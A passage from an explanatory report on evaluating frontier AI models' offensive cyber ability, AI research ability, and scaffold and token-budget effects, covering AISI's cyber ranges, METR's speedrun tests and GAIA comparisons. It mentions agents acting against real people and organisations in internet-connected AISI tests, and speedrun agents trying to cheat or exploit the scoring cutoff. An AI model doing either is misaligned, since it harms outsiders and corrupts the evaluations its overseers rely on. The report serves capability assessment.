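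A planted flaw makes a failure easier to interpret, because the tester knows the agent missed something, whereas ordinary software may have no flaw to find. But a planted flaw may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. Booz Allen bases its scores on network traffic and computer logs, so an agent can't pass by claiming to have found something.

Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-5, runs a set called FrontierCyber, in which the agent gets real software or hardware and a specific security objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

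| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved at every level except the highest, Elite, where it scored zero despite its perfect score on ExploitBench, another test of exploitation. The levels don't reliably reflect how hard the tasks are for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium.

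A model can also show hacking ability by finding flaws in real-world software. Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old. Such flaws are stronger evidence of ability than a benchmark score if other people confirm them. But readers can't work out a success rate, because they don't know how much code the model searched or how many of its reports were wrong.

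### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI has used its separate cyber tasks to estimate a time horizon, on the same principle as METR's. The horizon is the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. At the revised rate, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold.

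AISI noted that METR's figure for software tasks was similar, at 4.2 months. This makes it less likely that the faster rate is peculiar to AISI's tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the revised trend predicted. AISI said it couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The difficulty arises partly because the tasks were too easy for the two models. Both succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even with the token limit, so the results didn't show how long a task would have to be for their success rate to fall to 80%. Suppose the longest task takes an expert eight hours and a model passes such tasks 98% of the time. Its 80% horizon would be about 145 hours if METR's curve had a slope of 0.6, but about 45 hours if the slope were 1, and the tests would provide almost no information about which slope is right.

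The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps the comparison between models fair, but it also lowers their scores. An attacker who wants to get into a particular network has no reason to stop at that limit. According to AISI, success rates without it would have been too high to calculate a horizon reliably.

British politicians have nevertheless relied on these doubling times. In December 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on them when he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The estimates support the claim that progress is fast, but they don't show when any particular danger will arrive. AISI warns against treating any one benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

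### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers. The agent starts on one machine with an objective, such as taking control of the whole network, and must explore, get into other machines, and recover when something fails. Testers can make a range harder by adding steps or defences, or by not planting a route to the objective. They can record whether the agent finished and how many steps it completed.

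AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from the first look around to full control, and AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In April 2026 it completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps over all ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. (CyberScoop gives 24 as Mythos Preview's average.)

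Mythos Preview's attempts varied widely. If three completed all 32 steps and the average across all ten was 22, the seven that failed averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement is uncertain. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two versions, 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, overlap a great deal. A small change in the agent could also double its success rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and one failure ended the attempt, a success rate of 96.3% per step would give 30% for the whole range, and 98.4% would give 60%.

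GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. Help Net Security reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, while gentic.news gives an earlier count of 2 of 10. This difference is too small to change an assessment of the model.

"Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May it completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The seven-step range was at first harder for the model than the 32-step one, which is a reason not to compare ranges by number of steps.

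Both ranges were easier than a well-run company network. After the April test, AISI said the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and had no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

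*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found similar limits using a public set of ranges. Leading systems could already exploit real web flaws, move through company-like networks, and alter their attack code to get past defences on a machine. But they missed less visible ways in and struggled with long chains of action after entering a network, and their results varied a lot from run to run. When the ranges had defences, the agents left warning signs that a defender could notice.

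### Zero Energy

AISI wanted a range that would stay difficult for longer, so it spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the new range has stronger defences than The Last Ones and that, unlike in the earlier range, its builders didn't deliberately plant a route to the objective.

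The fullest press account of the technical report, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the setup. The company's Windows accounts and computers are divided into three separately administered parts, for corporate use, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, traffic inside the network is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The agent started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but had no network account. The testers told it only to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research part's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

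AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and announced these results on 1 December 2026:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
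| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, about 29 times the limit in AISI's time-horizon tests. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the relevant comparison is with how long a human attacker would take. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, but it can't say precisely how much harder.

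The agents' methods are perhaps more interesting than the success rate. Both Astra models treated the range as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. An agent that can investigate an unfamiliar system may keep making progress for as long as the run is funded, instead of failing once it has tried every attack on a list.

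AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, but two did so the first time AISI used it. The mistake is easier to understand given AISI's estimate that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double in the five months AISI spends building a range.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence about its success rate on this network (95% Wilson interval 76% to 100%). But every run had the same machines, defences and mistakes, so Zero Energy counts as a single task for predicting success elsewhere.

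In Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests, which require a whole attack from planning to completion, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A single range can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, because a model just below the required level fails every time and one just above it may always succeed. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

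### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI published a long list of caveats with its results. Some of the conditions made the agents' job easier than a real attack would be, while others made it harder:

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | The result shows the models' ability, not what users of the public versions can get them to do |
| Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Easier |
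| Some Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, were off because they worked badly in the simulation | Easier |
| The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier |
| A router fault let the agents reach protected internal services directly | Easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Mixed: there were fewer ways in, but also less to search |
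| Internet access was off | Probably harder, since the agents couldn't look anything up |
| No person guided the agents | Harder |

(Turning off the internet also protects outsiders. In other cyber tests that AISI ran with open internet access, agents acted against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes; a later section covers this.)

The router fault matters most for interpreting the result because it let the agent's machine pass as one inside the network, so the agent didn't have to break into the outer computers first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as an unintended start from "a position of assumed compromise". The models still had no login credentials and had to defeat hardened services to reach the administrator's password. The result is good evidence of what they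 can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can break in from outside.

The fault also complicates the claim that the agents found a route where experts had seen none. Diario TI, drawing on another summary, reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective. But the fault was in the network AISI built, and AISI's own checks missed it, so part of the agents' success may have come from a mistake that a review of the design couldn't have caught. The fault made Zero Energy less secure than its design. The success isn't meaningless, though, since real networks contain such mistakes too, and finding them is much of an attacker's work. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

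Starting inside a network can be realistic. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through a public-facing application, a phishing message, the misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. A range without real users can't test phishing, which might be easier for a model than attacking a hardened server. The fault gave the agents an advantage over an attacker at the network's edge, but they lacked the working account that many real attackers begin with.

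The objective was also narrow. The agents had to obtain one password hash, which, like a flag, makes scoring clear. They didn't have to find and remove the company's research, keep their access for weeks, or cause any damage. An attacker who steals data or holds a company to ransom has to do some of these things, and each gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

The tests may also understate the models' abilities. AISI describes the results as a lower bound, and says that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. It didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled person working with a model might do considerably better than the model alone, particularly in choosing a target and avoiding attention.

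OpenAI classes both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the rating under the second criterion. That seems reasonable, although the hardened target was a simulation with several protections missing. Zero Energy provides little evidence on the first criterion, for which Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenge is more relevant.

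### What this means for real networks

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he didn't regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks.

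For that reason, Haigh thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix flaws within hours instead of days. He also expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, because they closely follow the leading models. The developer's safeguards would then offer much less protection, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them.

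How well a result from a range applies to a real network depends on how well defended the network is. The absence of defenders in the test hardly matters for a company with old software, weak passwords and nobody watching its alerts. Zero Energy was probably harder to attack than such a company's network in most respects, so the result is a strong warning. But the test leaves out the main obstacle to attacking a company with a good security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which gives defenders time to notice unusual activity and disconnect a machine, if someone acts on the alerts.

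AISI's plans after the April test included both automatic detection and real-time response to attacks. Zero Energy had security software on its machines but no one to respond. *AgentCyberRange* gives some reason to expect that defenders would notice the agents, since the systems it tested left warning signs. But those systems predate both Astra models. Nobody told the Astra models in Zero Energy to stay hidden, so their behaviour in that test is a poor guide to how quietly they could work if an attacker asked them to.

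The low cost may matter more to defenders than the perfect score. If an agent broke into only one real network in 50, and each attempt cost $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost), the attacker would spend about $8,400 per successful break-in. The success rate is made up, and the calculation leaves out the cost of getting a model without safeguards and the risk of being caught. But a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into can profit from a success rate that would be poor on any test range.

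## Tests of AI research and development

A model that can hack could do harm directly, whereas the risk from a model that can do AI research is that it could bring other dangerous abilities sooner. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the worry about recursive self-improvement (RSI). If a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, the next model arrives earlier and does even more of the work on the one after that. Each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

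Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the point at which its AI speeds up the work enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. Evaluators can see faster progress only after the resulting models exist, so they also want tests that give an earlier warning.

### Equal hours for agents and experts

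The eight-hour research problems in METR's time-horizon tests come from RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed the problems so that most human experts could make progress in a full eight hours. Each of the seven problems comes with a working but mediocre solution and a scoring program that participants can run as they work. One problem is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script produces. Another is to predict the best settings for a large training run from small runs.

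The scores use the normalisation described earlier, with the starting solution at 0 and a strong reference solution at 1. Where the raw result is a running time, RE-Bench takes its logarithm first. Suppose the starting program takes 400 seconds and the reference takes 100. A program that takes 200 seconds then scores 0.5, and one that takes 50 seconds scores 1.5, because each halving of the time adds 0.5. Without the logarithm, those programs would score 0.67 and 1.17, and a participant who went far beyond the reference would get little extra credit.

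Wijk, Lin and colleagues, who built RE-Bench, compared agents with 61 human experts, who made a total of 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents led early because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, while a person may need the first hour or two to understand unfamiliar code.

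The 32-hour figure is the best result from several people's separate attempts, not the result of one person working for four days, so some of the experts' advantage comes from picking the strongest person. Equal time also doesn't mean equal cost, since two hours of an agent's work cost much less than two hours of an expert's. RE-Bench's cost comparison left out the price of running experiments.

These results are out of date, since they come from 2024 agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing better on the RE-Bench problems than on the rest of METR's tasks, so the experts' narrow lead at eight hours has probably gone. High scores are also harder to trust because the problems are public. And a pass mark set at the average eight-hour human score can't distinguish between models that all clear it.

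### Competitions and replications

MLE-bench, published by OpenAI researchers in 2024, compares agents with humans using existing results from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The agent trains a model and submits its predictions, and the benchmark uses the original leaderboard to determine what medal they would have won. In the first tests, o1-preview earned at least a bronze in 16.9% of the competitions, or 34.1% with eight attempts at each. But the human competitors often had months, and many of them later posted their solutions online, where they could have ended up in a model's training data.

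PaperBench, which OpenAI researchers released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped write rubrics totalling 8,316 items, and a judge model grades the agent's code and results against them. The best agent in the original tests, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the credit. On a subset of three papers, machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. As on RE-Bench, the agent led in the early hours, but people later overtook it.

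Scores on both benchmarks have since risen quickly, so the first results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even high scores leave some research skills untested. An agent that reproduces a paper doesn't have to choose the question or the method, because the researchers already chose them and reviewers judged the work worth publishing. A Kaggle competition supplies the dataset and the measure of success. METR (2026) adds that a model may find good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" problems and still be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimised heavily.

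### The budget at which people catch up

In the same July note, METR proposed a measure based on the point where the two curves cross. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it people do. Let a(x) be the agent's percentage improvement after spending x dollars, and let c be the cost of each 1% improvement by people. The horizon X is then the solution of

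a(X) = X / c.

Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for its first $500 and then nothing more, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. The horizon is $2,500, the spending at which people catch up with the agent. A sensible manager would stop the agent at $500 and hire people for any further improvement, saving $2,000 on the first 1%. METR calls this saving the cost saving. It is the largest value of c·a(x) − x, where a(x) is the improvement the agent finds for x dollars and c is the amount people need per unit of improvement. METR thinks the cost saving represents an agent's economic value somewhat better, but that the horizon is easier to explain and estimate.

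Even if an agent beats a person for $1,000 under this definition, a company that runs it twice may not get twice the gain. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks quickly at first, but those branches are already bare when it is run again. People can reach higher, so they can keep picking after the agent has run out. On this model, an agent's performance relative to people depends on how much agents have already worked on the problem, not on how much people have.

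Other ways to combine score and cost can fail. A tester can report the score at a very large budget, but if the score never levels off, the choice of budget is arbitrary. Another METR note (METR, 2026) points out that the cost of reaching a fixed score is infinite for any model that never reaches it. The expenditure horizon has a similar weakness, since it doesn't exist if the agent's returns never fall below those of people. That result would still be informative, because if it happened throughout leading AI research, many developers' policies would count it as automated AI research.

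### What a 1% improvement costs people

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants must reach a set prediction error on a fixed dataset using eight Nvidia H100 chips, but they can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) had argued in April that such contests are useful evidence because the work resembles real AI research and the contests have a long record of human effort. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, is now widely used elsewhere.

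To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors. They estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total and had made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but for the six records they totaled much less than the contributors' estimates, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

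| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per 1% | About 16 | Estimate from two people's memories and a model's corrected guesses |
| Value of an hour | $150 | Assumption, based on a junior AI researcher's salary |
| Human computing costs | None | Left out as small |
| Agent's spending | Up to $10,000 per run | Model calls and chip time |
| Agent's speedup | 0% to about 1.5% | Measurement, with repeated timing runs |

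The human side of the comparison is weak. The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone allows a cost of anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The model's estimates for individual records also bore little relation to the contributors' reports. One contributor reported spending 40 hours on a small change that required a lot of reading and experimentation, while the model estimated about seven.

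The reported hours leave out some human effort. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversation. Spread over his 18 records, that would add about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the 24-hour average that the two contributors reported. Leaving out computing costs matters less, because each contributor spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one told METR that ideas were the bottleneck.

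METR also has to assume that the cost of a 1% gain stays constant over the range it compares. In a standard model of research, efficiency A grows at the rate (dA/dt)/A = R·A^(−β), where R is research effort and β describes how much harder progress becomes as A rises. As training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, A doubled, but the cost of another 1% gain barely changed. That implies 2^β ≈ 1, so β is close to zero. METR found this surprising because the easiest improvements usually come first. It doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

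### Six models on the speedrun

METR started six models from record 78, a March 2026 training run that took about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 chips at once and spend up to $10,000 over five days. The agents could test a candidate any number of times, and the scaffold prompted them to continue when they tried to stop early.

Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many small changes and keeps the fastest result will sometimes keep a change that only had a lucky run. When METR timed the apparent improvements again, more than 40 times each, those from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, and both models had horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, a little over a second.

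At METR's estimated price, people would have achieved Opus 4.8's gain for about $3,750. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost. The two results seem to conflict because they come from different situations. A timed task ends when the agent passes, whereas the speedrun agents kept spending money looking for improvements that contestants had missed in two years. Experiments also made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents always had 32 chips available and probably used them wastefully.

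Cheaper experiments would save money but wouldn't lengthen the horizons much. Once an agent's progress has nearly stopped, its horizon can't be much longer than its final gain multiplied by the human price. For Opus 4.8, that limit is 1.5 × $2,500, or $3,750, and its estimated horizon of $3,300 is already close to that. The agent would have to find more improvements to get a much longer horizon.

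This also makes the horizon sensitive to the human price. METR recalculated it under three assumptions. The gains in the table follow from dividing each horizon by the assumed price:

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Gain at that budget | GPT-5.5: horizon | Gain at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

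METR expected the gain at the crossing point to be fairly stable even if the human price was wrong, and it is for prices between $2,500 and $10,000. At $1,000, though, people overtake both agents almost immediately, before the agents have found their main improvements, and GPT-5.5 ranks ahead of Opus 4.8. The $14,400 horizon is also larger than the budget of a run, so it depends on an assumption about what further spending would have achieved. The measured speedups are therefore more reliable than the horizons calculated from them.

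The contest's maintainer reviewed the work of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept. These accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. His favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds data to the chips, which the model arrived at by examining how long each training step took. But he described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 generated around 650 variants of its solution, largely by varying a few settings.

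Other changes exploited the fact that a run ends when the error reaches a target. One froze part of the network when the error was very close to the target, but the maintainer rejected it as too brittle. In earlier versions of the task, agents had tried to cheat more directly, so METR put the timer and the error calculation in files the agents couldn't edit.

The choice of starting record also involves a trade-off, because models may remember how an older record was beaten, while a newer one leaves fewer easy improvements to find. In trial runs from a record set in 2024, Opus 4.7 announced that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", which it evidently remembered from training. Starting from record 78 avoided this, since none of the models knew about later records. But a record that recent already contains improvements made by AI, so some of the easy ones are gone before the test begins.

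METR concluded that agents working alone had contributed little to the speedrun, given the roughly $250,000 of human labour behind it. This conclusion covers models up to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends. The agents also had no human partner. A person choosing promising directions and an agent doing the tuning might do better together than either would alone, although METR notes that people have sometimes done worse with AI help than without it.

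### Work without a clear score

Unlike the speedrun, which is scored by time, much of AI research has no automatic measure of success. No program can determine, for example, whether a research question is worth six months' work. METR's November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments, which takes a similar skill to reviewing a research proposal because both require recognising good reasoning without an answer key.

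Newsroom America reports that the models graded the arguments less well than people did. It also reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar may mark an acceptable attempt, while "useful" means a design METR would want to run. If so, the models have improved a good deal in a year but haven't yet produced a design worth adopting.

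It is hard to produce a useful design, especially for an organisation that has spent years designing evaluations. To interpret a score of zero, we'd also want to know how many designs by capable human researchers would pass if the judges didn't know who had written them. If METR's staff would reject most of those too, the score is weaker evidence of a shortcoming specific to AI.

### Can skill at engineering make up for weak judgment?

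Agents are likely to do better on scored tasks than on work that requires judgment, because developers improve their models by reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. In the speedrun, agents could run hundreds of experiments but mostly used them to adjust settings, which fits this pattern.

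The speedrun also shows that an agent with poor judgment can speed up some research projects much more than others, depending on how much of the work is finding the right idea. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 of 25 hours exploring ideas, most of which failed. An agent that did everything else would have saved him at most five hours, making him 1.25 times as fast. For another record, almost all of the 16 hours went into tuning an idea from an existing paper, and an agent might have saved nearly all of that time.

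OpenAI's records of its own research show similar unevenness between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents there still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. But a company can still speed up if its researchers supply the judgment. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, which is at least consistent with this. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the estimate refers to well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

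Agents might also make up for poor judgment by testing many more ideas, so that they don't need to know in advance which are good. Whether this works depends on how much time and computing each experiment takes. A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes, and METR expects that some improvements to the later stages of training, or to the way a finished model runs, also take little computing to test. But a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn how good a new method for training a leading model from scratch is. Small trial runs can help, but someone has to judge which of their results will hold at full scale.

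The trend in agents' judgment is hard to measure. A rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year is fast, but the scale has only a few steps and depends on the opinions of one organisation's staff. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He thinks a fuller understanding needs much more research. Evaluators can currently measure fairly precisely how well agents improve a program in timed tests, but they have only a handful of expert verdicts on whether agents can decide which program is worth improving.

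## Experiments that change the agent and keep the model

A model that designs poor evaluations or misses a security flaw may lack the ability, or the agent built around it may be limiting it. Each score in the previous sections depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget. To find out how much the scaffold and budget contribute, researchers change them while keeping the model fixed. These experiments also guide elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability.

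### One model in several scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was an ordinary ReAct loop. In the second, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a plan without tools, then received the plan in a fresh prompt and carried it out. In the third, planner-actor-rater, the same model played all three roles. The planner divided up the task, the actor did the work with tools, and the rater reviewed progress and could ask for revisions. Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold.

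Starace registered several predictions before collecting the data. One was that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, since they should need less help. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, counting attempts lost to a fault as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
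| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, the prediction held only on the easy questions. On the hard ones, the strongest model had the largest gap between agent designs. Opus 4.7 answered 84% of the Level 2 questions correctly with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct.

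The size of that gap is uncertain. Many Claude attempts with the two structured scaffolds ended because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the software couldn't read. The gap for Opus is 28 points if those attempts are left out and 14 if they are counted as wrong. The true gap is probably in between, because the lost attempts had been fetching web pages and may have involved harder questions than average. Subtracting the worst of three scores from the best also tends to overstate the difference between scaffolds. The result can't be negative, so some gap would appear even if the scaffolds were equally good, and GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points may be little more than noise.

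The ReAct agent had a full web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with that of the tools. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, so the results don't show how much the scaffolds would matter with it on.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) tested reasoning models after sceptics suggested that METR's simple scaffolds were understating time horizons. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in METR's ReAct agent, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

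Neither product did significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples and Codex had it in 14.5%. METR notes that people usually check in on these products as they work, but in its tests the agent works alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, the variant that OpenAI trained for that scaffold, but doubts that it would more than double the horizon.

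METR's and Starace's comparisons differ in the scaffolds they cover as well as in reasoning mode. METR compared scaffolds that were already reasonable choices for each model. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Starace measured the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, which is the relevant figure for a tester who picks one without trying others. A very poor choice can have a large effect. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025) as reporting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

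Many published comparisons change the model and the scaffold at once. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They found that earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. A scaffold can also inflate scores if data leaks into it, and the team had to discard all its results from one customer-service agent for this reason.

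Models may still rank in the right order when tested with a poor scaffold. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking of models stable. Rankings are therefore more reliable than absolute scores when all models use the same scaffold. But safety thresholds depend on absolute scores, which a scaffold can shift by 20 points.

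### Success as a function of tokens

Testers can study the budget in more detail than the scaffold, because one long attempt shows what would have happened at every smaller limit. If attempt i first produces a correct answer after κᵢ tokens, the success rate at budget t is

S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / (number of attempts).

Suppose four of five attempts succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 12 million tokens. The score is then 40% at a limit of 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 20 million. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, but an agent that knows its budget is running out may rush to submit something.

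McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They ran six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each of two feedback conditions. The agents could use far more tokens than usual, compact their history and submit up to 999 answers. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. (HealthBench, which grades medical answers on a continuous scale, used the best answer's score.)

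| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Raised to | Average gain in points |
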